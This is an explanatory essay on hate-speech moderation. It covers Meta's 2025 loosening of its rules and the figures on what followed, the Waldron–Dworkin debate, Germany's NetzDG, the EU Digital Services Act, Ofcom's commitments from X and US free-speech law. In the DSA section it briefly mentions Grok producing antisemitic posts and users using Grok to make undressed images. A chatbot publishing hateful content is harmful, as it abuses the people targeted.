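Warnings, filters and replies all leave a hateful post in place. Removing it protects everyone who would have seen it, but a mistaken removal silences someone who did nothing wrong. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company had been making too many of these mistakes and would remove fewer posts. Meta simultaneously changed how it looks for hateful posts and which posts it counts as hateful.

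### How enforcement changed

Meta kept automatic detection for illegal and severe material, such as child sexual abuse and the promotion of terrorism. For less severe violations, including most hate speech, it now relies more on users' reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. For teenagers, it continued to hide some less severe material, such as bullying, without waiting for a report.

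Suppose someone writes "Belgians are vermin" and a classifier scores the post at 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the software removes the post, perhaps before anyone has read it. Raising the threshold to 0.9 leaves the post up until somebody reports it, even though it still breaks the rules.

### What the rules stopped forbidding

Meta also renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and shortened the list of banned statements. These examples compare Meta's rules of February 2024 with those in force since January 2025:

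| Statement | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| "Belgians are vermin" | Banned | Banned |
| "I hate Belgians" | Banned | No longer on the list of banned expressions |
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | Banned | Allowed |
| "Trans people don't exist" | Banned | Allowed |
| "Immigrants are criminals" | Banned | Allowed |

Meta's policy explicitly allows allegations of mental illness "when based on gender or sexual orientation", citing political and religious debate, but still bans them against other protected groups. The company also deleted a ban on denying that a group exists, which allows statements such as "trans people don't exist". Internal guidance went further than the public text. Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people* quotes an example of what moderators should now allow: "A trans person isn't a he or she, it's an it."

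The change for immigrants is less obvious. Meta protects people from attacks on their immigration status only in the more severe of its two tiers. It moved allegations of ordinary criminality to the lower tier, so calling immigrants criminals no longer breaks the rules, though calling Belgians criminals still does. Maguire (2026) reports in *Meta documents on allowed 'offensive' speech scrutinized at Australian inquiry* that Meta told the inquiry it separates offensive speech from content it believes is likely to cause harm offline. The documents also listed "Black people are more violent than whites" as allowed.

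Some accounts overstate the changes. Meta kept its ban on comparing Black people to farm equipment but moved it to another part of the policy, under harmful stereotypes. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) wrongly lists the comparison among the attacks that Meta now permits.

### The case for removing less

Meta's main argument was that it removed too many posts by mistake. It said it had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes, excluding its action against large spam attacks. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the change "means we're going to catch less bad stuff," but said Meta would also take down fewer innocent people's posts, according to Information Age, an Australian technology news site.

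Meta's old system wrongly silenced some members of the groups its rules were supposed to protect. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, said it had restricted Jewish users who were trying to argue against antisemitism (Michael West Media, *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*, 2026).

Free speech groups had made similar complaints. FIRE, an American free expression group, said the changes closely matched its own recommendations, including fewer false positives from automatic flagging. The digital rights group EFF was also encouraged at first, and mentioned reports that Meta had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content by mistake. But after reading the new rules, EFF objected that they allowed dehumanising statements about vulnerable groups, and regretted responding to what was "essentially a marketing video".

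EFF's two responses show that the two changes need separate defences. A high error rate is a good reason to raise a threshold, but it does not explain why users should be allowed to call people mentally ill for being gay but not for their nationality. Zuckerberg defended that change by arguing that restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". He announced the changes less than two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office and cited the recent elections among his reasons.

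### The objections

When Meta rewrote its policy, it removed the statement that hate speech creates intimidation and exclusion and "in some cases may promote offline violence" (Fortune, 2025). According to a human rights critique in Tech Policy Press, deleting the sentence does not erase the evidence from Myanmar and Ethiopia, where hate speech preceded mass violence. GLAAD, an American LGBTQ+ media organisation, also denounced the changes. Some Meta employees were furious, according to interviews and leaked internal messages that 404 Media published.

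In April 2025 the Oversight Board published its first decisions to address the new policy. The board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* says Meta announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without telling the public whether it had examined their effects on human rights. The board asked Meta to assess those effects on LGBTQ+ people, immigrants and people in poorer countries, and to report progress every six months. It also asked whether less automatic detection would do more damage in countries at war or in crisis.

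The board did not ask Meta to return to its earlier approach. In the same set of 11 cases, a majority let Meta keep up two posts that misgendered transgender people, because they dealt with matters of public debate and were unlikely to incite imminent violence. The board overturned Meta's decision to leave up three posts supporting violence during the 2024 riots in Britain. In two other cases, Meta had wrongly removed a drag artist's video over a slur the artist used about themselves, and had missed a dehumanising comment about people with Down syndrome. None of the outcomes depended on the January changes. Paolo Carozza, one of the board's chairs, told the Washington Examiner (*Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*) that no rule can capture every way people use the same word, so "there are trade-offs".

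### What Meta has reported since

Facebook acted on 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024 and 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest number since 2018 according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By the third quarter of 2025 the number had fallen to 1.2 million, 79% below the last quarter of 2024. Instagram's number fell from 7.4 million to 2 million over the same period. In July 2026, the Australian royal commission on antisemitism, set up after the Bondi Beach attack of December 2025, asked Good what had caused Facebook's drop. He said he did not know and would not speculate.

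The share of hateful content that Meta found before anyone reported it also fell, by 7% in the first quarter of 2025, according to Social Media Today. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines this figure as a share of the content the company acted on. If users post 100 hateful messages and Meta removes ten, nine of them before a report, the rate is 90% even though 90 messages stay up. People often misread the figure as a share of all hate speech. LSJ reports that Andre Oboler, who runs the Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI) in Australia, told the commission that Meta had for years reported catching over 90% of hate speech before anyone saw it.

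Meta's reports cover mistakes and prevalence across all its policies:

| Period | Mistaken removals | Changes in prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Halved in the US since late 2024 | Bullying and violent content up slightly on Facebook |
| April–June 2025 | Down by more than 75% in the US | Violent content up on Facebook |
| July–September 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram | Several increases, which Meta attributed largely to changes in labelling |
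| October–December 2025 | Steady, except for a bug that briefly more than doubled false positives | Violent content down on Facebook |
| January–June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Violent content up on both, nudity down on Facebook |

The last row comes from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which runs to the end of June. Hateful conduct was not among the exceptions in any of these periods. Appeals and restored posts fell in early 2025, which Meta linked to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Fewer removals would lead to fewer appeals even if the error rate had stayed the same, so the drop is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

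### What the avoided mistakes cost

Fewer mistakes cannot account for the whole fall in Facebook's removals unless about four in five of the old removals were wrong. Meta's own estimate was one or two in ten. The table below takes the middle of that range, 15%, for late 2024 and 10% for the third quarter of 2025, and assumes that these overall error rates also held for hate speech:

| Hateful items on Facebook | October–December 2024 | July–September 2025 | Fall |
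|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly acted on | 4.93 million | 1.08 million | 3.85 million |
| Wrongly acted on | 0.87 million | 0.12 million | 0.75 million |

On these assumptions, Facebook made about five fewer correct removals for each mistake it avoided. Some of the 3.85 million would be posts that the new rules allow. Meta would not count these as misses, but the people they insult might. The rest would be false negatives, unless users were posting less hate speech.

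The result depends on the assumed error rate. Hate speech is harder to judge than nudity, so Meta may have made more mistakes with it than with most content. If half of the removals in late 2024 were wrong, the change spared about 2.8 million acceptable posts but resulted in 1.8 million fewer correct removals, which is a much better trade-off.

Meta's published precision figures cannot settle this, because hate speech removals hardly affect them. Meta counted more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Post Millennial. With precision above 90%, that implies at least 365 million total removals. The 1.2 million hateful items are about 0.3% of these. If Facebook had been wrong about every one of them, its overall precision would have changed by a third of a percentage point. Meta could show how good the trade-off was by publishing its precision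 for hateful conduct alone.

Meta has acknowledged such a drawback in another policy area. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes. Meta then took steps to counter the rise, and prevalence fell at the end of the year after the company adjusted its automatic detection.

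### Why steady prevalence proves little

Meta has responded to critics by saying that the prevalence of hateful conduct, meaning its share of all content views, has not risen. Good put it at roughly 0.02%, or one view in 5,000. The large drop in removals does not prove that users see more hateful content, because each deleted post counts as one removal whether three people or three million saw it, while prevalence depends on the number of views.

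Steady prevalence doesn't prove that users see no more hate speech than before, because Meta measures prevalence against its own rules. The digital rights organisation SMEX made this objection to the first report after the change. As a hypothetical example, 200 out of every million views in late 2024 might be of posts that the old rules banned. A year later the number might be 300, but with 100 of those allowed under the new rules. Meta would report 0.02% both times, although views of what it used to call hate speech had risen by 50%. Meta could check for this by having reviewers label the same sample of views under both sets of rules.

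The measuring method has also changed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that new training changed how reviewers labelled the samples used for the estimates. In March 2026 Meta said it would begin using AI tools to help measure prevalence. Rounding to two decimal places also hides small changes in the estimates, because 0.016% and 0.024% both become 0.02%.

An average also does not show who sees the hatred. OHPI's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* converts Meta's percentages into 577,430 views of hateful content a year per 100,000 Australian Facebook users, and 791,758 per 100,000 on Instagram, or about six and eight views per person. Few people would notice so little if it were spread evenly, but the average would be the same if most users saw none and a small minority saw hatred every week. Meta cannot say whether Jewish users, for example, are in any such minority.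 Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can’t measure antisemitism* reports that the company does not track which groups hateful conduct targets.

### What outsiders found

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, looked at comments aimed at members of the US Congress. After the January changes, violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600, hateful comments quadrupled, and bullying doubled, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025" (The Star's *Watchdog*, 2026).

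Both could be true, since abuse of a few hundred politicians can quadruple without noticeably changing an average over billions of views. Meta also did not address the threats in its reply, and these fall under a different policy. But the CCDH's counts do not show that the new policy caused the rise. Meta began promoting more political content at the same time, which probably brought politicians more comments of every kind. 2025 was also a tense year in American politics.

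Surveys have a similar problem. In one reported by 404 Media, users of Meta's platforms said they felt less safe after the change. But their complaints included faked sexual images, too many ads and no longer seeing friends' posts, so the answers partly reflect general annoyance with the sites. People angry about a policy may also be more likely to answer a survey about it.

Tests of reporting are more informative, because Meta now depends on users' reports. In January and February 2026, ADL researchers reported 150 accounts and 103 posts on Instagram that they judged hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7%, according to Israel National News. OHPI (2026) records that Meta removed 54% of 950 reported Facebook posts in one of its samples, compared with 64% of reported videos on TikTok, 24% of posts on X and 17% on Reddit. Each organisation chose what to report and decided what broke the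 rules, and the two samples covered different material, so neither figure is Meta's general success rate. Still, both suggest that many users who report hatred will not see it removed.

### Who bears each kind of error

When Meta wrongly removes a post, the author loses an audience and sometimes, as the Oversight Board noted in the drag artist's case, some income. Meta notifies the author, who can appeal, and a successful appeal gives Meta a record of the mistake. Meta has no such record when its software misses a hateful post, unless someone reports it.

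The person who reports a post is often its target, who has to read the abuse first. If "Belgians are vermin" appears in a group whose members all agree with it, probably nobody will report it. Good told the commission that Meta carefully monitors how much it misses in this way, and that reporting is still "a very effective mechanism". The commission heard about at least four antisemitic posts, published during its hearings, that Meta initially decided broke no rule. Meta removed them only when someone asked it to review that decision.

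Meta has not reversed the rewrite of its rules. The board had also recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the policy. The word presents being transgender as an ideology. A year later Meta had not acted, according to an article reposted on longform.social, and the word was still in the policy in late November 2026.

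## Laws that require or forbid removal

American law left Meta free to relax its rules. In much of Europe, some hateful posts are crimes regardless of a platform's rules, and regulators can fine a company that fails to deal with them. Philosophers disagree about whether a democracy should ban hate speech at all.

### Waldron and Dworkin

In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), Jeremy Waldron observes that most people can go to work, to a shop or to school without wondering whether others will accept them there. He calls this confidence "assurance" and argues that a society owes it to all its members. He imagines a Muslim father in New Jersey walking with his children past a sign that tells people not to serve Muslims or let them in. Waldron worries that the father can no longer count on ordinary treatment, and that people who agree with the sign learn that others share their view. He does not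 think the law should protect the father's feelings. One sign does little harm by itself, but the harm from many signs builds up, like pollution from cars.

Ronald Dworkin made the opposing case in several places, including his foreword to *Extreme Speech and Democracy* (2009). He held that a majority may fairly impose a law only on people who had the chance to speak against it. Suppose a café owner despises Belgians, and a law against discrimination forces him to serve them. That is fair if he was free to argue against the law before it passed, but not if another law had forbidden him to say what he thinks of Belgians. On this view, banning hate speech weakens the legitimacy of the laws that protect minorities.

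Waldron's best reply is that a well-drafted ban still leaves the café owner plenty he can say. He can campaign against the discrimination law and argue that businesses should choose their customers, as long as he doesn't call Belgians vermin. The discrimination law then loses little legitimacy. Britain and Germany both ban some hate speech, and few people would conclude that either country has no right to enforce its equality laws against racists.

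The best answer on Dworkin's side is that such a ban may not achieve much. A calm leaflet arguing that Belgians are unfit to be citizens threatens their standing at least as much as an insult does. If the law allows the leaflet, Belgians don't get the assurance Waldron wants for them, but if it bans the leaflet, it suppresses an opinion and Dworkin's objection applies in full. The case for the ban therefore depends largely on how much of the harm comes from the abuse rather than the opinion behind it.

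Dworkin's objection applies to governments. A platform that deletes a post under its own rules does not make the state's laws less legitimate, but this is less clear when it deletes the post under threat of a fine.

### Germany's 24-hour rule

Germany introduced such fines in 2017. More than a million refugees had arrived in the previous two years, and hatred of them had spread on social media. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, first got Facebook, Google and Twitter to promise prompt removals, then decided the companies were not taking users' complaints seriously. Parliament then passed the Network Enforcement Act, known as the NetzDG.

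Germany's NetzDG required networks with more than two million registered users in the country to act on complaints, but only about posts that the criminal code already forbade. As Heldt explains in *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (2019), networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish reports twice a year, and all covered networks had to delete "obviously unlawful content" within 24 hours. The deadline for complex cases was seven days, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *German Companies Report on the Implementation of New Hate Speech Law* (2018). Fines of up to €50 million applied from January 2018, but only for systemic failure, as Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* notes, so a network would not be fined for missing a single post.

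If a reader in Munich reported a post saying "Belgians are vermin", the social network would usually check it against its own rules first and might delete it worldwide if it broke them. Otherwise, the network would check the post against the criminal code and, if it was illegal, block it only in Germany. Because networks check their own rules first, it is hard to tell which deletions the NetzDG caused and which would have happened anyway.

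In the companies' first reports, for the first half of 2018, YouTube counted about 215,000 reported items and Twitter 265,000, but Facebook only 1,704. Facebook had made its complaint form hard to use. In 2019, in a case that Tonneau and colleagues cite, the Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for under-reporting complaints rather than for leaving hateful posts up.

According to the legal magazine JUSTICE, the government concluded in an evaluation published in September 2020 that the law had clearly contributed to changes in how networks handled complaints. For this evaluation, the justice ministry had commissioned a legal study, *Evaluation des NetzDG* by Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues (2020), which used questionnaires sent to the networks. Companies have an interest in describing their own procedures favourably.

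### Did the networks delete too much?

The NetzDG punished networks for leaving illegal posts up but not for deleting legal ones, so critics expected them to remove legal posts too. Critics could point to an example in the first week of January 2018, when Twitter blocked the account of *Titanic*, a satirical magazine, after it parodied a far-right politician's remarks about Muslims. Lawmakers did not give users a right to have such decisions reviewed until 2021.

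One case cannot show how common the mistakes were. In the first reports, YouTube removed or blocked 27% of reported items, Facebook 21% and Twitter 11%, which suggests that the networks did not simply delete whatever people complained about. But the reports don't show how many of those items were legal.

For *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), the think tank The Future of Free Speech had lawyers assess the legality of comments that had disappeared from Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. In the German samples, 99.7% of the deleted Facebook comments and 98.9% of the deleted YouTube comments were legal.

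These figures are weak evidence about the effect of the NetzDG. The Future of Free Speech acknowledges that the platforms, pages or channels may have deleted the comments, and a newspaper that removes insults from its own page is not acting under the law's 24-hour rule. Platforms also ban plenty of legal material, such as spam. At least 87.5% of deleted comments were legal in each of the three countries, including Sweden, which had no comparable system of fines. A better test would compare the share of legal posts among deletions before and after the law took effect.

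### What happened to hatred online

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, compared behaviour before and after the NetzDG. They collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for refugee and scored them with Perspective.

Tweets about refugees might have become milder anyway as fewer refugees arrived. To allow for this, the researchers compared users whose earlier tweets had been in the most toxic quarter with everyone else:

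Effect = change in toxicity among the most toxic users − change among other users

In a made-up example, the most toxic users' average score falls from 0.55 to 0.46, while other users' falls from 0.33 to 0.31. The effect is −0.09 − (−0.02), or −0.07. The researchers' actual estimate was −0.073, about 19% of the average score before the law.

In their example, "Refugee scum must be removed from Germany" scores 0.92, and "these refugees should get out of Germany" scores 0.84. A drop this size is about enough to remove the insult but keep the demand. Waldron could call this a success, because the opinion can still be expressed without the abuse. Dworkin's supporters could answer that refugees who read the milder sentence are hardly more assured of their place in Germany.

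The 19% may be too high, because people whose tweets are unusually toxic in one period will, on average, post somewhat less toxic tweets in the next, even if nothing else changes. In the study's other comparison, which avoids this problem, tweets by followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) became only 5% less toxic relative to other users' tweets. Both figures exclude tweets that Twitter had already deleted, so they reflect both the deletion of hateful tweets and people writing fewer of them.

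The law does not seem to have driven people off social networks. The researchers compared visits to Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube with visits to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, in Germany and in other wealthy countries. Use of the four networks in Germany was 8.1% higher than these comparisons predicted. The researchers suggest that hate speech may have been keeping some people from taking part, as Waldron's argument implies. In an experiment described earlier, hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on Facebook. Both results could be right if toxic posts hold the attention of existing users but discourage others from joining.

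### What happened to attacks on refugees

To measure the law's effect offline, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a record of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents kept by two German organisations. More than three-quarters were cases of damage to refugees' homes, and 1,693 were assaults. If online hatred contributes to such attacks, a law that reduces it should have the largest effect where many people had been reading it. They estimated this exposure in 4,466 municipalities from the number of local people who used the AfD's Facebook page. They checked whether incidents fell further in places with more AfD followers per head, after allowing for each place's usual number of incidents and for national changes over time.

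| What they measured | Comparison | Result after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-refugee incidents | Municipalities with more and fewer AfD followers | 1% fewer for each standard deviation more followers |
| Incidents with several attackers | The same comparison, against incidents with one attacker | Effect twice as large |
| Attitudes to refugees | The same people before and after, by social media use | No improvement found |
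| All hate crime | Germany and a weighted mix of other countries | About 250 fewer crimes a year |

The 1% is a difference between places, not the total fall in Germany. A standard deviation measures how much places vary. If one town had one standard deviation more followers than another, its incidents fell by about one percentage point more. The effect is small, and the estimate assumes that incidents would have followed similar paths in both towns without the law. The researchers found similar trends before the law, which supports this assumption but cannot prove it.

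The larger effect on group attacks suggests that the law may have made attacks harder to organise, rather than making people think better of refugees. The figure of 250 comes from a rougher comparison, since countries record hate crime in different ways, and it includes crimes against groups other than refugees.

The researchers leave open whether the law did more good than harm. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán report no significant decline in political discussion but say that long-term self-censorship needs more study. In other work, they found that removing toxic posts can distort online debate about as much as removing whole topics. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, suggest having language models "soften" hateful posts instead of removing them. This would preserve the topic, but unless the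 writer approved the new wording, the platform would be publishing words under the writer's name that the writer did not write.

### The Digital Services Act

On 17 February 2024 the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to all online platforms. According to HateAid's *Mixed feelings* (2024), it was ultimately to replace the NetzDG. It sets no general deadline for removing a post. Instead, it regulates how a platform reaches its decisions. If the reader in Munich reports "Belgians are vermin" today, the process runs as follows:

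1. The platform must assess the complaint promptly and carefully. If the post is clearly illegal and the platform leaves it up, it can become legally liable for it.
2. If it removes the post, it must tell the author why, naming the law or rule that the post broke and disclosing any use of automation in the decision.
3. The author can appeal to the platform free of charge for at least six months, and so can the reader if the platform leaves the post up. Software alone may not decide the appeal.
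4. Either of them can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform, or to court.

The right to be given reasons may be less useful when a language model makes the decision, because the model's explanation may only repeat the rule, as happened in Chance and Chang's tests.

Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Because suppressing legal speech counts as a risk, these platforms have less reason to delete every doubtful post than they did under the NetzDG.

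The process can be slow. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, reported 231 illegal items to platforms between April 2024 and March 2025. In its *Policy Briefing 1 Jahr DSA* (2025), HateAid complains that such content often stays up too long or never comes down. Enforcement is slow too. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation of Meta that covers scam advertisements. It published its first conclusions on the advertisements 32 months later, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can still reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

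A revised voluntary code of conduct from January 2025 also brought back a deadline. Companies including Meta and X promised to try to review at least two-thirds of hate speech notices from designated monitors within 24 hours.

Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, objects that the NetzDG and the DSA put private companies in charge of limits on free expression. The DSA's appeals partly answer this objection, but only for people who use them. The company still decides first, and few users are likely to go to court over one deleted comment.

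### The Commission's cases against X

The Commission has investigated X since December 2023. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million for misleading users with its blue "verified" ticks, keeping an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to comply, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports. None of the three breaches involved failing to remove hate speech, although obstructing access to data makes hate speech on X harder for outsiders to study. The investigation into whether X does too little to curb hatred was still open in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*.

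A separate case about Grok began in January 2026, after X users had used the chatbot to alter photographs so that people, including children, appeared undressed. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). None of the three annual risk reports X had produced by then mentioned Grok as a possible risk.

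Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that X should have included it because Grok is either part of X or a related system. Her example is sexual images, but the same reasoning would apply to the antisemitic posts of July 2025. If the Commission agrees with her, a platform that adds a chatbot will have to consider beforehand what the chatbot might say in public, as well as what users might post.

### Britain's targets for X

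Britain's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to have systems for removing illegal content swiftly once they know about it, but without a fixed number of hours. The regulator, Ofcom, has negotiated one with X. In December 2025 it began checking how the largest platforms handle reports of illegal hate and terrorist content, after organisations that monitor extremism had sent it evidence that such material was staying up. On 15 May 2026 Ofcom (2026) accepted these commitments from X:

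- X will review reports made through its British tool for illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours.
- It will talk to expert organisations, some of which had been unable to tell whether X was receiving their reports.
- It will block British access to reported accounts if it finds that a banned terrorist organisation runs them.
- It will send Ofcom performance figures every quarter for a year.

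The time targets allow some delay. If X receives 1,000 reports, reviews 850 of them in five hours each and takes five days over each of the other 150, the average is about 22 hours and X meets both targets. The commitment is to review posts, not to remove them, so X would also meet the targets if its reviewers wrongly cleared every post within an hour.

X's first quarterly report came in October 2026. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X*, an Italian news report on Ofcom's update, says that X met its targets and seemed to be responding faster than at the start of the year, though Ofcom will check the figures with its own tests. But Ofcom doubted that X's tools for removing hateful and terrorist content work well, because the same material seemed to reappear. It had also heard mixed accounts of whether X was keeping up its work with outside experts. Reviewing a post quickly does little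 good if someone can upload it again, so Ofcom would need to measure how often that happens.

Ofcom is also investigating X over Grok's sexual images. In February it concluded that it had no jurisdiction over xAI for this purpose, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), so the case concerns X as the platform. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records that X fixed a fault that had let some unverified users see pornography. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content but kept the part about illegal content. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it has not yet reached a provisional finding against X.

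Meta, TikTok and X went to court over Ofcom's demands for data on how many posts they removed or restricted and how many users saw harmful content. X called the request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said complying would cost millions of pounds. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports that the High Court rejected their case on 30 October. This kind of data could help show whether fewer removals have led users to see more hatred, which Meta's published averages cannot establish.

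### Why American law protects most hate speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court recognises no general exception for hate speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

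The Court went further in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), striking down an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger on the basis of race, religion or gender. The city had used it to prosecute a teenager accused of burning a cross in a Black family's yard. The Court held that the city could punish trespass, arson or threats, but could not single out hostile messages on the topics it disliked.

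The US Supreme Court has not always protected hate speech. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* (1952), it upheld a conviction for a racist leaflet under a law against defaming racial and religious groups, a law close to the kind Waldron defends. The Court has never formally overruled that decision, but its later rulings have left it with little force. Today, saying "Belgians are vermin" would be legal in every state, but telling a Belgian baker that her shop will burn tonight could be a criminal threat.

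### Laws that forbid removal

The First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, so Meta may delete posts that no state could ban. In 2021 Florida and Texas tried to limit this freedom because their leaders believed platforms were silencing conservatives. Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts because of the views those posts expressed. Under such a law, a platform that allowed posts condemning Nazism might also have to allow posts praising it.

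The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It sent the cases back without striking down either law because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority explained that a platform makes an editorial choice, much as a newspaper does, when it decides which posts to include in a feed and which to leave out. A state may not override that choice to create what it considers a better balance of views.

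Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but wondered whether the same protection applies if a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool determine what counts as hateful, since it is then less clear that a person has made the editorial choice. Her question matters more now that platforms are using language models to make these decisions. A company that writes a detailed policy prompt can more plausibly claim that it chose what to remove than one that lets the model decide what is hateful.

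### Laws that demand disclosure

Some states have asked platforms for information instead. A 2022 California law required large platforms to tell the state twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. They also had to report, for each category, how many posts they flagged and acted on, and how often they reversed decisions on appeal. Such figures would help outsiders judge Meta's 2025 changes.

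X sued, arguing that California was forcing it to take positions on contested political questions and pressuring it to remove legal speech. The state replied that it wanted only transparency. American courts usually allow the government to require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as a food's ingredients. But in September 2024, a federal appeals court held that the reports required more than facts, because a company cannot say whether a post counts as hate speech or racism without expressing an opinion. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

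The court's reasoning is stronger for the definitions than for the counts. A platform that already publishes a hate speech rule expresses no new opinion when it reports how many posts it removed under that rule. But the counts depend on the categories, and if the state chooses them, a platform with no category called "extremism" would have to create one.

After a racist gunman killed ten Black people in Buffalo in 2022, New York required social media sites to publish a policy on how they would respond to "hateful conduct" and to give users a way to report it. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who runs a blog with a comment section, objected that he would have to publish the state's idea of hate speech on his own site. A federal judge blocked the law in February 2023, and in August 2025 an appeals court asked the state's highest court to clarify what the law required.

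New York's second law, the Stop Hiding Hate Act of 2024, resembles the California law X had defeated. X sued again in June 2025, citing a letter in which the New York law's sponsors refused to meet the company because of Elon Musk's record on content moderation. X argued that the letter showed the sponsors wanted to influence what it removes.
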